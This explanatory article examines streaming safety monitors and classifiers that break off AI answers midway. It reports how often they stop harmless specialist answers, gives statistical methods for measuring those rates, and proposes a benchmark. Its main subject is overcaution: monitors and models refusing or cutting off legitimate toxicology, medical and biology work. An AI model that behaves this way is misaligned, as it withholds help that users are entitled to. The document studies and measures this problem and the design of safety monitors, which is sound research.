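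NExT-Guard's stopping points closely matched the points where people had marked harm as beginning. The other two monitors, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and SCM-7B, were both trained on token labels, and they fired near the beginning of answers much more often than harm began there. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two had overfitted to keywords, and they show a few examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream fires too soon, at an alarming word.

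The way Li and colleagues labelled SCM's training data lends this some support. They had a language model pick out the harmful sentences in each harmful answer, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. In a harmful sentence about heating a flask, "heating" and "flask" would both get the label. SCM could learn to treat such words as signs of harm, in the same way that harmless cues become refusal triggers, although the words are also labelled "safe" wherever they appear in harmless answers.

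But a stop before the first harmful word might be a correct prediction. Li and colleagues trained SCM to anticipate where an answer is going, and the monitor also reads the request. All 300 responses did become unsafe, so every early stop in this test ended a harmful answer. The test shows that two monitors fire early on harmful answers, but not how often they fire on harmless ones. It also compares overall spreads, so a monitor could match the human spread while firing early on some responses and late on others.

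Early flagging is common elsewhere too. Of the unsafe answers that PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That may be less hasty than it sounds, because in the 813 unsafe answers that *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) used for timing tests, the harm began in the first sentence 91% of the time. Answers like these give a monitor few examples of text that discusses something dangerous for several paragraphs and remains harmless.

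### Predicting harm is different from finding it

Whether an early stop is a mistake depends on what the monitor is supposed to do. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to detect where an answer becomes unsafe. Its training data label every token before the first unsafe one as safe, and every token from there on as unsafe or controversial. Kavumba and colleagues built a monitor, StreamGuard, that predicts whether the rest of an answer is likely to be harmful. Their example is an answer that opens "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor that detects only harm already in the text may let this pass, but most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful.

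StreamGuard's training target for a request *x* and an unfinished answer *y* is

V(x, y) = E[H(x, y + continuation)]

where H is a safety score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer and E is the average over likely continuations. To estimate it, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations, scored all 16 with a Qwen3Guard classifier, and took the mean.

A monitor that perfectly detected harm already written would never stop a harmless answer, but one that perfectly predicted harm to come would still stop some. Suppose that 12 of 16 continuations of a partial answer are fully harmful and four are fully harmless, which gives the predictor a target of 0.75. A monitor that stops at 0.5 would end every answer that begins this way, including the quarter that would have been harmless. The prediction is correct in those cases, but for an honest user the stop is as unwarranted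 as one caused by a faulty prediction.

Predictions also depend on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard's came from open models in the Llama and Qwen families, so the predicted risk will be too high if the guarded model produces harmful text less often than those do. Kavumba and colleagues also compared ways of combining the 16 scores. When they trained on the most harmful continuation instead of the average, StreamGuard caught 95.1% of unsafe answers in time, up from 92.6%, but its false positive rate on harmless answers rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful continuation lowered the false positive rate only slightly, to 4.1%, and reduced timely stops to 82.5%.

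The training data for the 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers labels every beginning of a harmful answer "harmful", even if the beginning is only the word "The". Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks innocent openings as dangerous. The effect may be milder than it sounds, because harmless answers in the training data also begin with "The", so the classifier should learn that the word is little evidence either way. What it learns about a rarer opening, such as the first lines on how a nerve agent works, depends on how many harmless training answers begin like that.

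### How often monitors flag harmless answers

Several of these papers ran monitors on harmless answers to XSTest's alarming-sounding requests. The table shows the share that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Kavumba and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | *PGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 4.6 to 5.4% | 3.80% | 0.76% |
| StreamGuard-8B | 4.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SentGuard | not tested | 4.62% | not tested |
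| PGuard, six versions | not tested | not tested | 1.4 to 2.4% |
| SCM-7B | not tested | not tested | 6.33% |
| NExT-Guard | not tested | not tested | 58.40% |

The first three monitors differ too little to rank. The percentages in the first two columns fit a set of 368 harmless answers, in which 3.80% is 14 answers and 4.6% is 17. No whole number of answers out of 368 gives the 0.76% in the last column, so *PGuard* seems to have used a different set, and its column isn't comparable with the others. Each paper also compares its own monitor with rival monitors.

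NExT-Guard, the monitor whose timing matched the human marks, did surprisingly badly on OR-Bench, a second collection of harmless material that looks harmful. It flagged 29.87% of the answers, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.13%. The set-up may partly explain this. NExT-Guard has no official settings, so *PGuard* had to choose a threshold, and a badly chosen one could produce figures like these. *PGuard* also ran NExT-Guard on a general-purpose model, whereas Fang and colleagues had mainly used a safety classifier. Even so, the comparison weakens the inference from early firing to false alarms, because Qwen3Guard-Stream fired too early on harmful answers but hardly ever fired on the harmless ones in this test.

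False positive rates also vary a lot with the material. SentGuard's rate averages 7.41% over five collections, but it is 4.49% on one and 15.20% on another. PGuard flagged 1.4 to 2.4% of harmless answers on XSTest and 6.5 to 12.3% on OR-Bench. None of these collections consists of long technical answers for specialists, so they don't give a reliable estimate for the toxicologist.

The *PGuard* tests suggest that most false alarms occur on requests rather than answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 10.46% of the harmless XSTest requests but only 0.76% of the harmless answers. A service that uses it for both checks would refuse harmless requests at the outset much more often than it would cut off harmless answers midway.

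### Alarming requests with safe answers

Checking a request means predicting whether the answer will be harmful before there is any answer to read. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, published in October, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) examined how poor that prediction can be. They put 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 usable answers. The source datasets labelled about 53% of the prompts "malicious", yet a language model acting as judge found only 3.66% of the answers harmful. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. The prompt and answer labels agreed in 50.46% of cases.

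Mishra and colleagues conclude that systems which reject alarming prompts withhold a lot of help, and that it would be better to start answering and monitor the output. The data don't fully support the first claim. The study counts any answer that doesn't comply with a malicious intent as safe, including a refusal. Some of the 93% were refusals, and blocking those prompts would not have deprived the user of any help. About five in six of the malicious prompts also came from collections of *prompt injections*, which are attempts to override a system's instructions and need not ask for dangerous knowledge. The study supports a narrower claim, that the prompt alone is a poor guide to what a particular model will write. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

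The researchers then tested how much of an answer a classifier needs. They trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on growing portions. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-answer score. The best, a version of Llama Guard, scored about 0.05 with only the request, 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with the whole answer.

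This result supports starting to answer, since even a short wait can give a system much more information. But it also shows the danger of checking too soon. When the same Llama Guard was given only the request, with its threshold set for complete answers, it flagged almost everything. Mishra and colleagues tested the classifiers at fixed points and didn't run a monitor that stops answers, so they don't report how often safe answers would be cut off.

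### What a low average can hide

Anthropic has published figures on how often both generations of its classifiers fire in practice. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its developers had prioritized resistance to attack. An improved version covering the same kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Another version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The 2026 system passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live conversations without affecting them.

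These figures include alarms on both the request and the answer in progress, so the rate of midway stops must be lower. The 0.05% also includes any correct alarms, and it isn't directly comparable with the launch figure for Claude Fable 5, which counts whole sessions.

An average over all traffic is a poor guide to any one field, which is the bigger difficulty for an expert. Most people use chatbots for recipes, emails and homework, so those conversations dominate the average. Suppose a service gives a million harmless answers, of which 2,000 are about toxicology. The monitor stops 400 of those and 100 of the other 998,000. The overall rate is 500 in a million, or 0.05%, but the rate in toxicology is 20%.

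The 2025 classifiers show a gap of this kind. Sharma and colleagues tested them on chemistry questions from two exam datasets. The false positive rate was 1.50% on MMLU, which has school and college questions, and 26.05% on the graduate-level GPQA. This seventeenfold difference within a single subject is large enough to take seriously, although the questions are short and the rates don't separate early refusals from midway stops.

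The classifiers probably stop some harmless answers because of how they were trained. Anthropic's researchers generated training examples from written lists of permitted and restricted content. In the published sample, the permitted content includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and the restricted content includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Professional chemistry falls between these categories. A process chemist who asks how to purify a legal compound uses many of the same words that appear in the restricted content.

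The choice of threshold can leave the gap in place. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat collection. A classifier can meet that target and still stop a large share of answers on toxicology if few conversations in the collection are about it.

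## How should the rate of unwarranted stops be calculated?

The same log can give several rates of unwarranted stops, depending on what the evaluator divides by. Three are useful:

- *Stops per harmless request* is the number of harmless requests whose answers broke off midway, divided by all harmless requests. It measures how often someone with a legitimate question loses an answer this way.
- *Stops per answer begun* counts the same stops but leaves out requests that the system refused before writing anything. It measures the risk once an answer is under way.
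- *Stop hazard* is the chance that the system stops an answer at a given token, provided it has not stopped it earlier. To estimate the hazard at token 200, divide the number of answers stopped there by the number still in progress when the model reached that token.

An evaluator should publish the rate of refusals before any output alongside these rates, because a system can reduce stops partway through by refusing more requests at the outset. Suppose a model breaks off 50 of 1,000 harmless answers, and its owner then adds a check that refuses 45 of those 50 requests before the model starts answering. Stops per request fall from 5% to 0.5%, but users still get 950 complete answers.

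### The rates for one medical test

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a collection of specialist medical exam questions, to Claude Fable 5. The model refused 305 of them. Of those refusals, 266 came back with no text and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. If the 266 were refusals before any output and the 39 were stops partway through, the rates are:

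| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All refusals per question | 305 ÷ 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Stops per harmless request | 39 ÷ 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Stops per answer begun | 39 ÷ (2,450 − 266) | 1.8% |
| Average stop hazard | 39 ÷ all tokens written | Unknown |

Quoting 12.4% as the rate of abandoned answers would overstate the rate almost eightfold. The hazard is unknown because the paper doesn't give the lengths of the answers.

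The counts most naturally give a rate of 1.6%, but both numbers used to calculate it are uncertain. An empty reply doesn't necessarily mean that the model wrote nothing, since some systems clear the text of an answer they have stopped. Okonkwo and colleagues consider the 266 empty replies consistent with a block before generation. They also logged token counts, which might show whether the model had written anything, but they don't report them for these replies. If the model had begun all 266 answers, the rate of stops per request would be 12.4%.

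The 39 are also ambiguous. The paper describes their reasoning as "blocked rather than returned", which could mean that the system withheld some answers after the model had finished them. Okonkwo and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it had a refusal stop reason or matched a list of stock phrases, so a complete answer containing one of those phrases could have been counted as a refusal. If none of the 39 broke off midway, and the 266 never began, the rate would be zero. The published counts are therefore consistent with any rate from 0 to 12.4%. They also come from a single attempt at each question, so we can't tell from them whether the same questions would fail again.

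### Why longer answers are at greater risk

A long answer gives a system more opportunities to stop it. Let *h*ₜ be the stop hazard at token *t*. The answer gets past that token with probability 1 − *h*ₜ, and it has to get past every token up to *T* to reach *T* intact. The chance of a stop by token *T* is therefore

P(stop by *T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_T)

With a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000 per token, the chance of an unwarranted stop is about 0.5% for an answer of 500 tokens, 3.9% for 4,000 tokens and 18% for 20,000. Keeping the chance below 0.1% for a 4,000-token answer would require a hazard below about 1 in 4 million per token.

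This is why the missing lengths matter in the medical test, where 39 of the 2,184 answers begun (1.8%) broke off. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, the average hazard would be about 6 in 100,000 per token. If that hazard stayed constant, a 4,000-token answer would have a 21% chance of breaking off. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the hazard would be about 1.8 in 100,000, and the chance for the 4,000-token answer would be about 7%.

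Published false positive rates for streaming monitors depend on length in the same way. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe output. *Any-Depth Alignment* and Yu and colleagues also count false alarms this way. A rate measured on answers of a few sentences will probably underestimate the rate for a ten-page report.

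Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined answer length in *TRACE*, which describes a detector of the same name that uses the product formula in its score. TRACE estimates a small probability of harm at each token and combines these estimates into a running total that can only rise. It flags the answer when the total passes 0.5. An estimate of just 0.001 at every token would bring the total to that level after 693 tokens. Training counteracts this by penalising high totals on safe answers.

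The researchers sorted safe answers from two datasets into five groups by length. On one dataset, S-Eval, most false alarms fell in the longest fifth, both for TRACE and for a rival detector called Kelp. The pattern was less uniform on the other dataset. Length may not be the only cause, because 50% to 85% of the safe S-Eval answers were refusals, depending on the model that wrote them. Refusals are usually short and easy to recognise as safe, so the longest group probably held more of the answers that discussed something sensitive.

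Checking an answer repeatedly as it is written can increase false alarms, but it doesn't always. Kelp flagged more safe answers when it could raise an alarm at any token than when it gave one verdict at the end. This happened in all six combinations of model and dataset, and in one the rate rose from 3.0% to 8.4%. TRACE flagged slightly fewer safe answers during writing than at the end in five of the six. It has one output for checking during writing and another for the verdict at the end. The two are trained together, and the one used during writing is trained on the total over the whole answer.

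### Why the hazard varies

Real hazards change along an answer, although assuming a constant hazard simplifies the arithmetic. A monitor that checks only at sentence breaks can't stop an answer mid-sentence. An explanation of nerve-agent antidotes is probably more likely to be stopped while it describes how the agent works than once it turns to treatment. A monitor's scores may also drift with position, as Schirmer and colleagues point out. A fixed threshold would then be stricter in some parts of an answer than in others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a related problem with detectors that read requests. One common design, trained on short inputs, fired too readily on long ones.

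Hazards also differ between answers, so the average hazard can fall even if no answer's own hazard does. If 100 of 1,000 harmless answers have a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have none, the average hazard at the first token is 1 in 10,000. By token 2,000, the system has stopped about 86 of those 100 answers, so the average hazard among the answers still in progress is only about 1.5 in 100,000. An evaluator who measured the first few tokens and assumed a constant hazard would predict that 33% of the answers would break off by token 4,000, but just under 10% would.

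Using the share of flagged tokens as the hazard is also a mistake, because scores at adjacent tokens are based on almost the same text and so are not independent. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 harmless answers of 1,000 tokens each, without stopping any, and flags one token in 1,000. If the flags fell independently, 63% of the answers would contain at least one. If they came in unbroken runs of 50 tokens, there would be only 20 runs, so the monitor would stop at most 20 answers, or 2%, once it was allowed to stop them.

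The product formula doesn't require independence, because each hazard in it is the probability of a stop given that the system has not stopped the answer earlier. Only the first flag in an answer therefore counts. The error comes from putting the wrong number into the formula.

### Answers that finish or reach the length limit

Most answers end because the model has finished, and some end because they reach the maximum length. *Survival analysis*, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can account for both. Here, tokens replace time, and a safety stop is the event of interest. An answer that reaches the length limit is *censored*, meaning that it had not been stopped by then but might have been stopped later. A normal finish is a *competing event*, because a finished answer can no longer be stopped midway.

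Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) apply these methods to language models in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, though not to safety stops. They treat correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems as competing ways to finish, and answers that reach a limit of 4,096 tokens as censored. An evaluator can do the same with safety stops. In this invented example, a model begins 1,000 harmless answers with a limit of 3,000 tokens:

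| Tokens | In progress at the start | Stopped | Finished normally | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 590 | 1% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 400 | 8 | 192 | 2% |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 200 | 6 | 94 | 3% |

The last 100 answers reach the limit. The system stopped 24 of the 1,000 answers, or 2.4%, which is the risk for this mix of short and long answers. An answer that needs all 3,000 tokens has to get through all three stages, so its chance of being stopped is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 5.9%. For simplicity, this calculation treats answers that finish within a stage as if they had lasted until its end. The 5.9% is more relevant to experts who ask for long answers.

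The two figures come from different formulas. If *S*ₜ₋₁ is the share of answers still in progress just before token *t*, the share that the system actually stops by token *T* is

*S*₀*h*₁ + *S*₁*h*₂ + … + *S*_T₋₁*h*_T

This gives the lower figure because normal finishes reduce *S*. The product formula ignores them and describes an answer that would otherwise run to *T*. It therefore relies on the assumption that short answers would have faced the same hazards as long ones if they had continued, which the data can't confirm. A short answer about a poison may have been short because it left out the mechanism. Measuring the risk on tasks that need long answers is safer.

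Dropping the 100 answers censored by the length limit would raise the overall rate from 2.4% to 2.7% and discard evidence that each ran for 3,000 tokens without a stop. Counting them as complete would also be wrong, because the system might have stopped some of them later. Survival analysis includes them up to token 3,000 and leaves them out of the calculation after that.

In the mathematics study, letting the hazards vary with position in the answer reduced the error of predictions for new questions by 3.0%, and letting them vary between questions reduced it by 6.4%. Safety stops may behave differently, but an evaluator should at least allow for both kinds of variation.

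A regression can do this. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the step at which an AI agent first makes a claim in a task of up to 20 steps. Adapted to safety stops, its equation is

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = α*ₜ* + **x** · **β**

Here *h* is the hazard at check *t*, α*ₜ* is a baseline for that check, and **x** contains facts about the answer, such as its subject and the model that wrote it. The data contain one row for every check on every answer until the answer ends. The coefficients **β** show whether, say, toxicology answers are at greater risk than history answers at the same length.

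### How many stops are correct?

A false positive rate measures how many harmless answers a system stops. It doesn't measure how many of its stops are mistakes, which also depends on how common harmful requests are. Assume that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, that the system stops 95% of harmful answers, and that it stops 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

| Requests | Number | Stopped |
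|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 1,000 |

Only 95 of about 1,095 stops, or roughly 9%, are correct, even though the system is accurate on both kinds of request and 999 out of 1,000 honest users never notice it. Most stops are mistakes because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

The share of stops that are correct depends heavily on the assumed share of requests that are harmful. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about 49% of stops would be correct, but if 1 in 100,000 were, only about 1% would be. Keeping the original share of harmful requests and cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would also make about 49% of stops correct.

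The same reasoning applies to figures from live services. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate across all traffic would be only about 0.05%. If 1 request in 10,000 was harmful and the classifiers caught 95% of those, as assumed earlier, 95 of the 500 flags would be correct and the other 405, about 81%, would be false alarms. The paper doesn't report the true share of harmful requests, so this split is only an illustration.

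### How precise is a measured rate?

Unwarranted stops are often rare, so a test may contain only a handful, and the usual margin of error works badly with so few. That margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of independent answers. With no stops at all it is zero, which suggests certainty even after ten answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show in simulations that intervals of this kind are too narrow for small tests, and recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For a 95% Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

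[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for the 39 stops in 2,450 medical questions runs from 1.2% to 2.2%. It covers only the chance variation from sampling questions, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about what the 39 and the 266 represent.

Small tests can't tell good systems apart. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), which tests a monitor for video, reports one interruption in 225 harmless streams, a rate of 0.4% with a Wilson interval of 0.08% to 2.47%. The paper therefore treats differences between rates below 2% as unresolved.

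Mistakes in the labels also matter when the measured rate is very low. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a monitor's checks on answers from two models, averaged over five datasets. It notes that nobody had fully checked the datasets for unsafe material, so the true rates may be slightly lower. If 1 in 1,000 "harmless" items were harmful, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%.

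A confidence interval does not correct for an unsuitable mix of tasks. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 0.2% of answers on the mathematics test GSM8K, 7.6% on GPQA Diamond and 13.2% on MMLU. An evaluator should therefore report subjects separately.

### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

Because models choose words partly at random, it makes sense to run each task several times. But ten attempts at one question are not ten independent answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging the attempts at each question first, then calculating the margin of error from those averages. If there are *n* tasks with *K* attempts each, the variance of the overall rate is

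(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *K*) / *n*

More attempts per task reduce only the second term. If a model always breaks off the same 2% of tasks, all the variance is between tasks, so repeating them adds no precision. Repeats are still useful in that case because they show that the model stops on the same tasks each time. If every task instead has the same 2% chance of a stop, there is no variance between tasks, and repeating a task adds as much precision as trying a new one.

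Similar tasks raise the same problem, for example ten questions about one poison. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger on real tests. A standard formula gives the factor by which the variance grows:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers in each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different groups) to 1 (identical). With 300 tasks, ten attempts at each and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 3,000 answers are as informative as about 545 independent ones.

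Qiu (2026) tested the formula on real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One test, GSM-Symbolic, contains many versions of each mathematics problem template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.65 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.24 points. The formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 2.77, but it grew by a factor of 3.52 in problems set aside for checking. A version of the formula that also allowed for the limited supply of templates predicted 3.49. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for versions of one template.

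### How many clean runs show that stops are rare?

If a test finds no stops in *n* independent tasks, the true rate could still be above zero. A rate *p* produces no stops with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 tasks produce no unwarranted stops, the upper limit on the rate is therefore about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no unwarranted stops, or about 4,700 with one. These limits are one-sided. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end, 0.13% after 3,000 tasks with no unwarranted stops.

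The tasks must be independent, but a test with no stops gives no way to check this, because its results are all identical and so contain no information about ρ. If the 3,000 answers were ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, it is cautious to use *n* = 300 and claim only that the rate is below 1%. Results from earlier systems can sometimes supply ρ. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Qiu used ten earlier systems to predict how much grouping would widen the spread for 119 others. The prediction was within 3% of the typical result, except when all the tasks came from one project.

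The clean answers must also be long enough. Three thousand answers of 500 tokens contain 1.5 million tokens, so by the same rule the average hazard could still be as high as 2 in a million per token. At that hazard, a 4,000-token answer would have a 0.8% chance of breaking off, eight times the 0.1% rate that the test seemed to rule out.

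## How can a benchmark detect unwarranted stops?

A benchmark has to use prompts that require long answers, and record where and why each answer ended, to detect unwarranted stops. Public tests of over-refusal mostly use short questions and give each reply a single label, so they are much better at finding refusals at the start of an answer than stops partway through.

### What the existing tests contain

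XSTest has 250 hand-written harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench applied the same idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. FalseReject and EVOREFUSE are newer collections of prompts that are harder for models to recognise as harmless.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026, giving each model 7,664 prompts from public tests, once per prompt. Those tests label 5,914 of the prompts as harmless. Two judge models from other companies read each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges called it one. A separate column shows how often the provider's classifier blocked Anthropic's Opus 5, the only model with a substantial rate of blocks.

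| Test | Harmless prompts | Refusals written by the model, lowest to highest of six models | Opus 5 blocked by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 to 2.8% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3 to 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.0 to 1.3% | 0.7% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5 to 5.7% | 3.3% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 100 | 3.0 to 10.0% | 4.0% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2 to 11.9% | 10.1% |
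| OR-Bench, hard part | 1,319 | 6.2 to 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 to 45.2% | 13.0% |

XSTest, OKTest and CoCoNot are nearly saturated. On XSTest, the most permissive models refused one prompt and the strictest refused seven, which is too few to rank them. FalseReject and the hard part of OR-Bench still separate the models. Some of the higher refusal rates on these two tests may come from prompts that are not clearly harmless, because the screening relied on each test's own labels.

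The classifier blocked Opus 5 on 517 of the 5,914 harmless prompts, or 8.7%. A benchmark that counted only refusals written by the model would have missed all of them. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of Opus 5's refusals. Jordan identified the blocks from the stop reasons and error codes that the service returned, but says only that they came "before or during generation" and doesn't separate the two. Jordan also writes that these refusals never reached the model, which can't be true of any that came during generation. Anywhere from none to all of the 517 could therefore be unwarranted stops.

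### Why late stops escape these tests

Most of the prompts need only a short answer, and evaluators often cap the length further to save computing time. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) ran XSTest with a limit of 192 tokens, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a limit of 128. In at least four of the latter's seven models, the answers that were not refusals averaged 122 to 124 tokens, so most of them must have reached the limit. Neither test could detect a model that would have stopped at token 500.

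*Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that only 31 of 8,512 refusals opened cooperatively and declined later. The decline typically began about 22 tokens in, and in 29 of the 31 cases the model had not yet given any of the requested content. These figures don't establish that late stops are rare, both because of the length limit and because the annotators examined only replies that a panel of judge models had already labelled as refusals. The panel may have labelled a reply with three useful paragraphs and a final apology as a normal answer, and the annotators would then not have examined it.

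Many evaluators detect refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of a reply. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I don't". With this method, an answer that begins well but breaks off in its third paragraph counts as complete. The method also misclassifies some openings. In Jordan's screening, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which tends to open its refusals conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore looks almost five times as restrictive as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as restrictive under the judges' ratings.

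Replacing the phrase list with a judge model helps, but a single label still doesn't show where the answer stopped. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a judge prompt with a five-point severity scale, from no refusal to a complete shutdown. The second point on the scale covers soft or partial refusals, including replies that omit key details. An answer that stops two thirds of the way through could therefore get the same score as one that reaches the end but omits a dose.

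### The should-refuse control

A model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmless prompts. A *should-refuse control*, a set of clearly harmful requests, shows whether a low rate of over-refusal comes from good judgment or from having no safeguards. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, include one in their benchmark for biological research. (It is unrelated to *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that a supplied text can't answer.)

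The main part of the benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same protein-design task for three targets, one per tier. The harmless tier uses a human protein, the borderline tier a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use tier a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Weidener and colleagues checked that prompts had similar lengths across the tiers and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier. These checks make it more likely that a model reacts to the target rather than the format.

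The control has 15 further prompts. Each explicitly asks for a procedure that would increase harm, with no defensive or medical purpose. The researchers ran every prompt five times on 19 models. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Refused, all 141 prompts | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Refused, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
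| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Ranked by overall refusal rate, Kimi K2.6 looks like the safest of the 19 models, but it refuses harmless prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Mistral Large 3 looks like one of the most useful to researchers, but it refused only one of 75 attempts at the control. To measure how well a model tells the prompts apart, Weidener and colleagues use *Youden's J*:

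J = (share refused of prompts that deserve refusal) − (share refused of harmless prompts)

J is 1 for a model that perfectly separates prompts that deserve refusal from those that don't, and 0 for one that refuses both equally often. When the dual-use prompts count as deserving refusal, Grok 4.20 has the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 scores 0.038.

That choice of prompts is questionable because the dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, and no experts judged whether refusing them was warranted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets a J of only 0.132 because it helps with most of them. With the control prompts instead, its J is 0.922, the second highest. The control prompts are a better standard for a benchmark of unwarranted stops because a model can't raise its score by turning researchers away.

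Fifteen prompts are too few, though. Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1 to 100% for a model that refused all 75 attempts, but this treats the attempts as independent. If the 15 prompts gave only 15 independent results, the lower limit would be about 80%.

*RefusalBench* also can't locate a stop. When a provider's filter removes a reply, the benchmark records a direct refusal, whether or not the model had begun to answer. For the control prompts, the software that detects refusals reads only the first 600 characters of each reply.

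### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal assembled from parts of these studies, none of which ran the whole of it.

1. Specialists write tasks from their own work that take at least 2,000 tokens to answer properly, and write a reference answer for each. At least three other specialists read the task and the full answer, and certify that they would be content for a stranger to have it.
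2. The specialists pair each task with a harmful one that has the same subject, format and length but a harmful aim. In some pairs the harm should become apparent only partway through the answer. Otherwise a system could pass by checking requests alone.
3. The evaluator fixes one token budget for all models, well above the length of the longest reference answer and with room for any hidden reasoning. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the request, also stays the same. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models, the refusal rates of the three models not made by Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points.
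4. Each model attempts each task several times, in a fresh conversation each time.
5. Software logs the text as it arrives, the stop reason, the token counts, any error and the name of the model that finished the answer. The log distinguishes safety stops from length limits and dropped connections, and reveals any fallback.
6. Judges who don't know which model wrote the answer mark whether it declined, where it did so, and what it had delivered by then.
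7. The evaluator reports stops midway separately from refusals before any text, and puts the results for the harmful tasks beside them. The number of tasks depends on how low a rate the benchmark needs to detect, as calculated earlier.

The annotation rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* is a good model for the sixth step. It asks four things about each reply:

- whether the first clause refuses, complies, pushes back against the request or deflects it
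- the exact words, between four and twelve of them, with which the first explicit decline begins
- whether any of the requested content comes before those words
- whether the whole reply delivers none of the request, an alternative, part of it or all of it

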